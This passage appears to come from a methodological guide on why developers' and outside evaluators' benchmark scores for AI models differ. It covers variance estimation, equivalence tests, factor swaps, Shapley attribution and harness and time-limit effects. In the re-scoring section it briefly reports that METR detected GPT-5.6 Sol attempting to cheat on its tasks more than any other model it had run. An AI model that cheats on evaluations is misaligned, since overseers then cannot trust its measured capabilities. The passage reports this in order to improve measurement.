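where the sum runs over the questions, v_A is the variance among run A's attempts at a question, and K_A is the number of those attempts. A common shortcut is to run the whole test five times and take the spread of the five totals. This is much less reliable, because five numbers say little about a spread. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the shortcut's estimate of the variance was itself about 500 times as variable as the estimate from question-level results.

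Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so ten attempts at each of 198 questions don't count as 1,980 independent results when the claim is about questions outside the test.

Lowering the temperature to make the answers steadier is a poor substitute for averaging repeated answers. Miller advises against it unless the low temperature is what is being studied, because it can change the average score and can turn prediction noise, which averaging removes, into data noise, which averaging doesn't remove. Also, if the published scores came from a higher temperature, a run at temperature zero uses different settings and doesn't reproduce either evaluation.

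### Tasks that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent, but tests often contain several questions about one passage, or several tasks in one code repository. A model that misreads the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so these questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for this grouping on three tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one. It was 1.9 times as large on a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, and only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

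Grouping tasks multiplies the required sample size, n, by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the average group size and r is the correlation, within groups, of the differences between the two runs. With 40 tasks in eight groups of five and r = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the 40 tasks provide about as much information as 18 independent ones.

Even a tiny r matters when groups are large. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, as groups. For two models 6.6 points apart, r was only 0.036, but the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621 because the gap came largely from a few subjects. That result concerns generalized accuracy, and a claim about only these 12,032 questions wouldn't need the correction if random variation in each answer were independent of the others. In agent tests this variation often isn't independent, because one overloaded machine can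 disrupt a whole batch of tasks.

### Small tests of agents

Tests of agents may have only a few dozen tasks, because each attempt can cost hundreds of dollars. The usual formulas are unreliable with so few results. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages over many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and known true accuracies. Intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Intervals corrected for grouped questions were also too narrow on small tests.

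Grok 4 solved one of 48 FrontierMath problems. The usual formula puts its accuracy between −2% and 6%, though accuracy can't be negative. If a model solves none of the problems, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0.4% to 11% for Grok 4.

The exact McNemar test is valid for small evaluations but has little power on them. If five tasks change outcome and all five favour the same run, the p-value is 0.06. With one attempt per task, the smallest difference that can reach 0.05 is six changed tasks that all favour the same run.

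Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, propose a way to get more from such data. Their framework, from the UK AI Security Institute, uses hierarchical Bayesian models. For two evaluations of one system, the simplest version would be

log-odds of success = overall level + task effect + evaluation effect

The model is hierarchical because it treats the task effects as coming from a shared distribution, whose spread it estimates from all the tasks. This pulls each task's estimate towards the average, more strongly for tasks with few attempts. The model is Bayesian because the analyst states a plausible range for each quantity in advance, called a prior, which the data then narrow. The result is a range of credible values for the evaluation effect, which is the gap the two teams care about. Larger versions add a term for each factor that the teams vary in their re-runs.

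Luettgau and colleagues applied their framework to GAIA, a 165-task test for AI assistants, using about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, an AI model passed either every attempt or none. A standard statistical model that predicts intermediate success rates fitted this pattern badly, and one with a separate success probability for each task fitted it much better.

Ten more attempts at a task that always passes add almost no information. But if a task passes all ten attempts in one evaluation and fails all ten in the other, the odds against a split this extreme arising by chance are about 90,000 to one. The transcripts of even one such task are worth reading, whatever the overall p-value.

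With so little data, the priors can influence the answer. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the analyst has to state them, so others can criticize them. That is fair, but two teams in dispute should agree on the prior beforehand, or report the result under both a sceptical and a neutral prior. Keller and colleagues use a closely related family of statistical models without priors, which they tested on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. Their intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages, but their method requires more assumptions about the data.

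### When the scores seem to agree

A p-value above 0.05 shows only that the comparison failed to find a difference between two evaluations, though it is often reported as agreement. A test with ten tasks will almost never find a difference. Luettgau and colleagues call such a result inconclusive, and Kotawala warns that two models are not necessarily equal when the gap between them is too small for the test to detect.

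To show agreement, the teams need an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they must choose a margin, which is the largest difference in either direction that wouldn't matter for the decision. They run two one-sided tests, one of whether the true difference is above the margin's lower end and one of whether it is below the upper end. Both must succeed at the 0.05 level, which is equivalent to the 90% interval for the difference lying entirely inside the margin.

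Suppose two runs on 198 questions get the same score, with 14 questions right only in A and 14 right only in B. The 90% interval for the difference in scores runs from −4.4 to +4.4 points, which is enough to show that the runs agree to within 5 points but not to within 3. If 15% of tasks change outcome between runs and the true difference is zero, showing agreement to within 5 points with 80% power takes about 510 tasks. This is slightly more than it takes to detect a difference of 5 points.

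Luettgau and colleagues suggest another rule, which compares the credible intervals for the two scores. If the narrower interval lies completely inside the wider one, they call the two performances equivalent. This rule has a serious flaw, because a noisier evaluation has a wider interval, which more easily contains the other. If one team gets 10 out of 20 tasks right, its interval runs from about 30% to 70%. The interval for another team's 60% on 1,000 tasks would fall well inside that range, but this doesn't show that 50% and 60% are equivalent. It is safer to compute an interval for the difference itself and compare it with a margin.

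### Epoch AI's check of self-reported scores

Epoch AI has used a test of this kind to check whether developers overstate their results. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model that it had run on GPQA Diamond itself and compared the developer's reported score with its own. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. None of the eight differences was larger than the standard error of Epoch AI's own score would explain (p-values ranged from 0.32 to 0.95), and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement appears to be rare.

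The last column below gives the 90% interval that an equivalence test would use, calculated from Epoch AI's standard errors.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error | 90% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | −2.4 to 4.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | −3.6 to 7.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −5.5 to 5.1 |
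| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | −1.8 to 7.4 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | −2.8 to 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | −2.7 to 5.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | −4.0 to 4.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −7.1 to 1.7 |

The check could have missed fairly large gaps. The standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so the smallest gap that would count as significant ranged from 3.9 to 6.3 points. A true gap had to be larger still, at least 5.6 to 9.0 points, for Epoch AI to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Only three of the eight models (GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3) pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, and none passes with a margin of 3 points.

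Across the eight results, the average gap is 0.7 points in the developers' favour, with a 90% interval from about −0.9 to 2.2 if the errors are independent. This is decent evidence that developers don't generally add several points to their scores, though an individual developer still might.

The standard errors may be too small or too large. They allow for noise in only one of the two scores, which makes the test too likely to find a difference. They also probably count the choice of questions as noise, even though both sides used the same 198 questions, and this makes the test too likely to miss a real difference. Evaluators usually average GPQA Diamond scores over 8 to 32 runs, according to Epoch AI, and with that many runs prediction noise would contribute only about a point. Most of the standard error of 2 to 3 points therefore probably comes from the choice of questions. Question-level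 results from the developers would show how large a gap the test could detect.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the check covers one test and one model per developer, and that it wouldn't reveal a bias in Epoch AI's own method. The only Anthropic model in the table is Opus 4.1, so the table omits the ten-point gap for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI did not find these differences statistically significant on 198 questions, and it saw about as much variation when it repeated the same implementation.

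These scores are close to the two in the worked example, where the invented question-level results made the gap significant. In the real case, however, 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest scores from several settings, and the extremes of a group lie further apart than a typical pair. Six settings would give 15 possible pairs, and a simple correction divides the significance threshold by 15, to about 0.003. A p-value of 0.036 would then not be significant. A real effect of a few points from prompt or temperature would also fit these data. Still, the experiment means that a six-point gap between two single runs on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence that anything differed, so the teams should compare their question-level results before they look for a cause.

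## How to design re-runs on the same checkpoint

If the question-level results suggest that something other than chance separates two scores, the teams can look for the cause in steps, starting with the one that takes the least work. First, they re-score the answers they have already saved, which requires no new runs. Next, each team repeats its own run unchanged. They should start swapping single factors only after these two steps, and test combinations only if the effects of the single swaps don't add up to the gap. The procedure assumes that both teams can query the same checkpoint.

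### Re-scoring the saved answers

In the invented case, the developer got 70 and the outside team got 50. Each team scores both sets of answers with its own grader, which gives four scores. If the developer's answers get 70 and the outside team's get 50 under either grader, scoring explains none of the gap. If the outside team's answers get 57 under the developer's grader, scoring explains about 7 points, and the teams can look elsewhere for the other 13. Re-scoring tests every step after the model has finished, including the rules for combining attempts and for handling errors, refusals and cheating.

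Two teams that apply different scoring rules to the same transcripts can publish figures that differ more than twentyfold. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. According to the trade magazine R&D World, METR calculated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

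Safety tests have the same problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* graded responses with a model, then checked what a simpler keyword classifier would have found in the same responses. The classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

Re-scoring can't recover an answer that the harness cut off, and a grader that inspects a database or a file system needs a saved copy of that environment as well as the transcript. If the grader is a model, the team should grade the same answers twice to see how much its verdicts vary. The teams can stop here if the gap under a common grader is too small to matter for their decision.

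### Repeating the original runs unchanged

A repeat shows how much a score moves when nothing has changed, and whether the published result can be reproduced. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. A single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

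The total score can stay nearly the same across re-runs while individual results change. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 computer-use tasks and got 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. In *AgentLens* (2026), the scores from five runs of GLM-5.1 on a coding test had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. If one of those 16 cases passes in one evaluation and fails in the other, the difference may be due to chance, so their transcripts are a poor place to look for the cause of a gap.

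Other systems hardly vary between runs. When *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times at low reasoning effort on 50 tasks from the computer-use test OSWorld, 42 tasks succeeded every time and six never did. The teams should therefore measure the noise in their own setup, since a figure from another model or test could be far too high or too low.

If both repeats are close to the original scores, chance is an unlikely explanation and the teams can start swapping factors. If the developer's repeat scores 60, the published 70 was either lucky or came from conditions that no longer hold. The developer should look for those conditions first, because swaps can't explain a score that its own team can't reproduce. If the average gap over the repeats is too small to matter, the teams can stop.

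Confirming a small gap takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified took about nine runs, and a 1-point gain took about 36.

### Swapping one factor at a time

The outside team now keeps its own setup but replaces one part, such as the harness, with the developer's. If the score rises from 50 to about 70, the harness alone is enough to produce the gap on this checkpoint. If the score stays near 50, the harness makes little difference in the outside setup, though it could still matter in combination with something else.

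Teams sometimes skip the repeats and go straight to this step, which makes the results hard to interpret. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models under four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks, once each. Changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 percentage points. But a 27-point change is only four tasks out of 15, and the paper estimates single-trial noise at 13 points, or two tasks. It sensibly presents the results as estimates and doesn't test them for significance.

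The component being swapped also has to be active during the runs, or swapping it will have no effect. Wang and colleagues, whose medical study compared whole harnesses, built another harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. One mechanism summarised older history when the context, the text the model can read at once, filled up. Without it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because the accumulated history exceeded the context limit in 67 of 72 attempts. The researchers had set that limit low so that the mechanism would be used. In the main experiment, which allowed longer contexts, summarising happened in only 2–5% of attempts, so it could explain very little of the difference between harnesses. Before re-running without a feature, the team can count in the logs how often it was active, and may be able to skip those runs if it rarely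 was.

Whether a component raises or lowers a score may depend on the rest of the setup. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five harness components, including tool use, planning and a prompt that asks the model to reflect on its work. Adding the reflection prompt to tool use lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, from 0.233 to 0.193, averaged over ten runs. The same addition raised the larger 70B model's score from 0.369 to 0.441, although Liu ran that comparison only once.

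Liu's results also give some support to simple swaps. A formula that added up the five separate effects accounted for 92% of the variance among the 32 combinations, and it predicted combinations left out of the fit better than a formula that included interactions between pairs. This is probably partly because tool use made by far the largest difference to the score. Adding up effects is a reasonable first guess, but the teams need to check it.

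The outside team and the developer can check whether the factors interact by changing one setting at a time. The outside team adds each of the developer's settings to its own setup, and the developer removes each from its own. With four factors, this takes eight runs and gives two estimates of each factor's effect. If the two estimates agree for every factor and the effects add up to the gap between the original results, the teams can stop. If the estimates disagree, the factors probably interact.

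### A worked example with two factors

Suppose the outside team's setup scores 50 and the developer's scores 70. Using the developer's harness alone raises the outside team's score to 58, and using the developer's token budget alone raises it to 54. These gains add up to 12 points, leaving 8 of the 20 unexplained. Those 8 could come from an interaction between harness and budget, or from a setting nobody has matched. A run with both the developer's harness and token budget shows which. In this example it scores 70, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 8 points.

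| | Outside budget | Developer's budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside harness** | 50 | 54 |
| **Developer's harness** | 58 | 70 |

The interaction is the amount by which the combined gain exceeds the two separate gains:

70 − 58 − 54 + 50 = 8

A harness that lets the model check and revise its work may help little if the model runs out of tokens before its first revision.

The share of the 20 points attributed to each factor depends on which factor the analyst changes first.

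| Order | Credit to the harness | Credit to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Harness first | 58 − 50 = 8 | 70 − 58 = 12 |
| Budget first | 70 − 54 = 16 | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Average of both orders | 12 | 8 |

Banks have the same difficulty when a forecast of loan losses changes from one year to the next. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the usual method, which replaces one input at a time and records the change at each step. The steps always add up to the whole gap, but the amount attributed to each input depends on the order of replacement. Averaging each input's amount over all possible orders gives its Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. In the example, this average attributes 12 to the harness and 8 to the budget.

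*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) lists the properties that make the Shapley value a fair convention. For example, the shares add up to the gap, two interchangeable factors get equal shares, and a factor that never changes the result gets nothing. But these properties don't make 12 and 8 the true split. The harness adds 8 points by itself, the budget adds 4, and another 8 appear only when both are present. The Shapley value gives each factor half of those last 8 points, but the four scores don't determine how they should be divided.

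Other figures are more useful for particular decisions. If the outside team can adopt only the developer's harness, it should expect to gain 8 points. If the developer loses its harness but keeps its budget, it will lose 16 points. A report should therefore give all four scores, or the 8, 4 and 8, and add the Shapley shares only if readers need one number per factor.

A Shapley share without these details can mislead. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) measured a search agent with four roles in all 16 combinations of the original model and a trained version. For one model, using the trained version only for reasoning added 18.8 points, close to reasoning's Shapley share of 20.6. In another case, the gain credited to reasoning appeared only when the trained version also controlled the agent's decisions, which the Shapley share alone would not have shown.

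Estimating an interaction requires precise scores. If each of the four scores has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 4, so an interaction of 8 is barely distinguishable from zero. The Shapley share of the harness, 12, has a standard error of only 2 because it averages two comparisons. Pairing the tasks would usually reduce both standard errors.

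### When there are too many combinations

Each additional factor with two versions doubles the number of combinations. According to Mei and Lin, computing exact Shapley values for k factors takes 2^k − 2 extra runs if results for the two original setups are already available. That is two runs for two factors, 14 for four and 30 for five.

Their count assumes that the results for the two original setups are already known. In a dispute between evaluators, the outside team may have only a reported number for the developer's setup, so it should also run all of the developer's known settings together. Otherwise, the effect of any setting it failed to match will look like an interaction between the settings it changed.

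Some combinations of settings can't be run. The developer's harness may need a tool format that the outside team's serving software doesn't support, or a budget may exceed the endpoint's limit. Mei and Lin recommend treating inputs that depend on each other as a single block. The teams can also group related factors, for example by swapping the whole harness first and testing its parts only if the swap changes the result. They should choose the groups before seeing the results, since the grouping can affect how much of the difference is attributed to each factor.

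Another option is a fractional design, which uses a planned subset of the combinations. With four factors, a well-chosen eight of the sixteen combinations can estimate each factor's average effect without interference from interactions between pairs of factors. However, each pair's interaction can't be separated from another pair's, so this design suits a dispute in which the teams mainly want to know which factors matter.

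### Interpreting the residual

Now suppose the outside team's combined run scores 66 instead of 70. The other three scores are as before, so the interaction is 66 − 58 − 54 + 50 = 4, and the gap breaks down as follows:

20 = 8 (harness alone) + 4 (budget alone) + 4 (interaction) + 4 (residual)

The Shapley shares are now 10 points for the harness and 6 for the budget, a total of 16. If the outside team had skipped the combined run and used the published 70, it would have overstated the interaction by 4 points and missed the residual.

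A residual of 4 points could be due to chance. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between 66 and 70 has a standard error of about 2.8, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly one time in six. The residual could also come from anything the teams haven't matched, such as the system prompt, the serving software, or a choice the developer's staff never wrote down. Attributing it to the evaluator or the model would be unjustified, because nobody has measured either effect.

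The most informative next run is a repeat by the developer, if they haven't already done one. If it gets 66, the original 70 was probably lucky or depended on something that has since changed. If it keeps getting 70 with the same checkpoint, harness and budget, the specification the teams share is missing a setting, and they should compare their logs call by call. The effects of mismatched settings can also cancel out, so a residual of zero doesn't prove that every setting matches.

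### Many prompts, graders and runs

Two versions of each factor are enough if the teams know which two they want to compare. But a question can have dozens of equally good wordings, and many models could serve as the grader. Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates how much the score varies with each of these choices. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that classical test theory instead combines all of this variation into a single error term.

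The method treats each result as a sum of an overall mean, a task effect, a wording effect, a grader effect, interactions between them, and noise from repeats. For an average over N tasks, V wordings, M graders and R repeats, the variance is

Var = σ²(task)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(grader)/M + σ²(task × grader)/(N × M) + … + σ²(repeat)/(N × V × M × R)

Each σ² measures how much scores vary because of the factor in brackets, and each term shrinks only as the numbers in its denominator grow. Using more tasks doesn't reduce the grader term, which is divided only by M, the number of graders. If the standard deviation between graders is 4 points, an evaluation with one grader leaves at least 4 points of uncertainty about how other graders would score it, however many tasks it contains. Averaging over three graders reduces that minimum to about 2.3 points.

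The team first runs a small pilot covering every combination of task, wording and grader, and estimates the variances from it. It then uses the formula to predict how precise other designs would be, which the literature calls a decision study. The pilot also needs repeated runs of each combination. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three, because with only one, noise can't be separated from the interaction of all the factors.

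*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this approach to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Messing gave 36 prompts to four models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, and kept 141 responses after dropping three refusals. Three grader models judged whether each response was safe. The full design used five versions of the grading prompt and eight repeats. The responses stayed the same throughout, so this was an elaborate form of re-scoring.

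| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × grader | 16.7% |
| Prompt wording × grader | 12.4% |
| Each other source | Under 5% |

The three terms that involve the grader added up to about 73%, and their total stayed between 68% and 83% whichever grader Messing left out. Prompt wording by itself and noise from repeated calls each contributed less than 0.5%. About 94% of the responses were clearly safe, and most of the variation came from the few borderline ones.

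Messing therefore recommends averaging over several graders before anything else. His baseline uses one grader and one wording for all 141 items. Using three of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design would cost 120 times as much as the baseline and reduce the error by only a further 5%. After graders, the best use of extra budget was more items on AILuminate and more wordings on Chatbot Arena, where people or grader models choose between two answers. He found that a small pilot led to broadly the same recommendations as a full study eight times its size.

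The advice changes when no model does the grading. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72% of the variance and prompt wording for under 3%, so Messing recommends sampling more questions first. He had excluded a fifth wording, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many responses to it were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance to 70%. One faulty prompt can account for most of the measured variance, so the teams should read some transcripts before trusting the shares.

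The AILuminate result rests on three graders, a small sample for estimating how much graders vary in general, and its statistical model doesn't account for a grader favouring particular systems. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded Messing's salary for the work, although the finding reflects poorly on evaluations that rely on a single grader.

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 11 of 12 settings, answers to two equivalent wordings of a question disagreed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. In Messing's MMLU study, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Both findings can be right, because a change in wording makes some questions easier and others harder, and the average barely moves. Two teams with different wordings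 will therefore see more tasks change outcome than two teams with the same wording, and will need more tasks to detect a real difference.

The share of variance from each source also differs between kinds of task. In Wang and colleagues' medical study, run-to-run variation made up 18% of the variance on average but 40% on data workflows, where models rarely succeeded. Sometimes no factor under the evaluator's control matters much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared 16 models' ratings of teaching, based on classroom transcripts, with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompting method accounted for only 15% of the error.

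The teams also have to decide what the score should describe. The harness's effect is part of the result if the claim is about a product as sold, but it is error if the claim is about the checkpoint. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analysed 22 agent benchmarks, including nine from one public leaderboard that had only two or three harnesses each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, and 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1.

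Variance shares can't explain a particular gap. A 44% share for graders means graders differ a lot in general, but the two graders in a dispute may happen to agree. The shares help a team decide where to spend its budget, but the team still needs the swaps to find the cause.

### Practical conditions

The developer needs to keep the original checkpoint, with its system prompt and serving configuration, and make it available under a fixed identifier. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. This kind of access lets an outside team change the harness or the safeguards while keeping the checkpoint fixed. Wang and colleagues had even more control because they ran downloadable models on their own machines, with the same context length and one-hour limit for every harness.

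The two arms of a comparison should run over the same days. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings alone can move coding agents' scores by several percentage points. A summary of that work, gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), adds that pass rates fluctuate with API response time, which depends on traffic and the time of day. If the outside team runs its own harness on Monday and the developer's harness the following Sunday, one harness could score higher only because traffic was lighter that day. It is safer to run each task under both setups within about an hour, in random order.

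Before the first new run, the teams should write down the factors, the order of the swaps, the tasks, the number of repeats, the scoring rule, how they will treat errors, and the smallest gap that matters. They should also set a stopping rule, because a team that checks the p-value after every batch and stops at the first significant result will too often find a difference where none exists.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is a good example to follow because it registered its plan publicly and listed 29 choices that an analyst could have made differently. A plan can change as long as readers can see what changed and why. When the items meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) turned out not to measure it, the study added a new benchmark in an addendum and kept the old items as a comparison.

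Both teams should be able to read all the logs from the re-runs. Wang and colleagues recorded every request, response and token count through a proxy, a program between the harness and the model. With such records, the teams could see, for example, if the "developer's budget" arm had in fact stopped at the outside team's limit.

### If the evaluator never gets the original checkpoint

Suppose the developer's score of 70 came from an older checkpoint, and the outside team can query only the current one. The current checkpoint scores 50 in the outside team's setup and 62 in the developer's. Changing the setup first therefore attributes 12 points of the 20-point gap to the setup and the other 8 to everything that still differs, including the checkpoint.

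The other order requires a score for the old checkpoint in the outside setup, which nobody has. If that score were 50, the setup would account for all 20 points of the difference. If it were 66, the checkpoint would account for 16 points and the setup for 4. Without that score, the outside team can't calculate the interaction or the Shapley shares, no matter how many times it runs the current checkpoint. The team also can't tell whether the 70 was a lucky run. A control model would help only partly, because the change in setup might have affected the old checkpoint differently from the control model.

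The developer could run the old checkpoint in the outside team's setup and share the logs. That would fill in the missing score, although the outside team would have to trust the developer about which checkpoint produced it.

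## Gaps caused by the test

If the outside team scores about 70 on the shared checkpoint after adopting the developer's whole test, some part of the test caused the gap. Each part affects the score through a different mechanism, so evaluators can often identify the responsible part from the logs before paying for more runs.

### Harness

A harness can make a capable model fail. For example, it may drop an error message the model still needs, reject a correct file edit because of its format, or stop the run while the model is still testing a fix.

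SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in software repositories. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moves GPT-5's score on it by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These are maximums, so two teams that chose their harnesses independently would often see a smaller gap. On the related SWE-bench Pro, Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

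An early dispute of this kind concerned OpenAI's o1. OpenAI reported 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified using Agentless, a harness that gives the model very specific instructions for each task. According to The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*, the researcher Alejandro Cuadron then got about 30% with OpenHands, which gives the model more freedom to choose its approach. Cuadron suspected that the more rigid method favours models that have memorised solutions. Another possibility is that o1 was poor at planning its own work, which detailed instructions would hide. Running both harnesses on bugs that developers fixed after o1 was trained would help separate these explanations, because o1 could not have memorised those fixes.

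Other comparisons have found almost no harness effect. METR (2026) tested whether its two general-purpose harnesses were limiting models' performance. One, ReAct, is a simple loop, and the other, Triframe, generates several possible actions before each step and carries out the highest-rated one. METR compared them with the developers' own coding agents and resampled the results to see how often each produced the longer time horizon. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was significant. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tasks have no user. GPT-5 ended many of its runs under Codex by offering further help, as it would to a user.

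METR also looked for tasks on which the developers' agents did much worse than its own harnesses, and read the transcripts of those tasks. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Without this check, METR would have blamed the harness for a fault in the scoring code.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three downloadable models under three harnesses on all 642 tasks of a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The best and worst harness differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Averaged over the three models, the harnesses scored 92.2%, 94.3% and 95.2%. The harness explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, even with this three-point gap, because most of the variance comes from differences between tasks and from luck in single runs. The two models with small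 differences already solved about 96% of the tasks, which left little room for a better harness to help.

Inkling was the weakest of the three models and had by far the largest spread. This fits the earlier suggestion that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness, but one model is not much evidence for it.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A much larger harness effect appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results on the same semi-private games under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation by summarising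 it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two scores that most coverage quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best under each harness and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, scores under the two harnesses differed by between 36 and 81 points. The gap varied so much because effort made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the other. ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run, so small differences within a column may be noise, but noise is very unlikely to explain a gap of at least 36 points at all six effort levels.

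OpenAI had described the likely mechanism in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same test. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Together, these changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI didn't publish the effect of each change separately, so their individual contributions are unknown.

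This account would also explain why effort mattered so much for Astra under the Standard harness. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to think more on each move to make up for it. To check for this loss in any pair of evaluations, an analyst can take one long run from each and compare the exact text the model received at, say, step 50.

### Time and token budgets

Some gaps between harnesses come from differences in speed. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher under Codex than under Terminus-2, the benchmark developers' baseline harness. With limits 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2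 was slower, and had mostly been running out of time on tasks that the model could solve.

As in the earlier example with a harness and a token budget, how many of those 20 points are attributed to each factor depends on which one the team changes first. It is therefore worth checking how many failures were timeouts before choosing which factor to swap. In the same study, timeouts accounted for over half of all failed attempts. The share ranged from 18% under Gemini CLI to 68% under Claude Code, although the two ran different models.

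The rule for grading unfinished work can matter as much as the time limit. Dan and colleagues gave each task 50 minutes and graded whatever the agent had written by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 of 642 tasks but still passed 65 of those 78. Counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered its score from 94.9% to about 85%.

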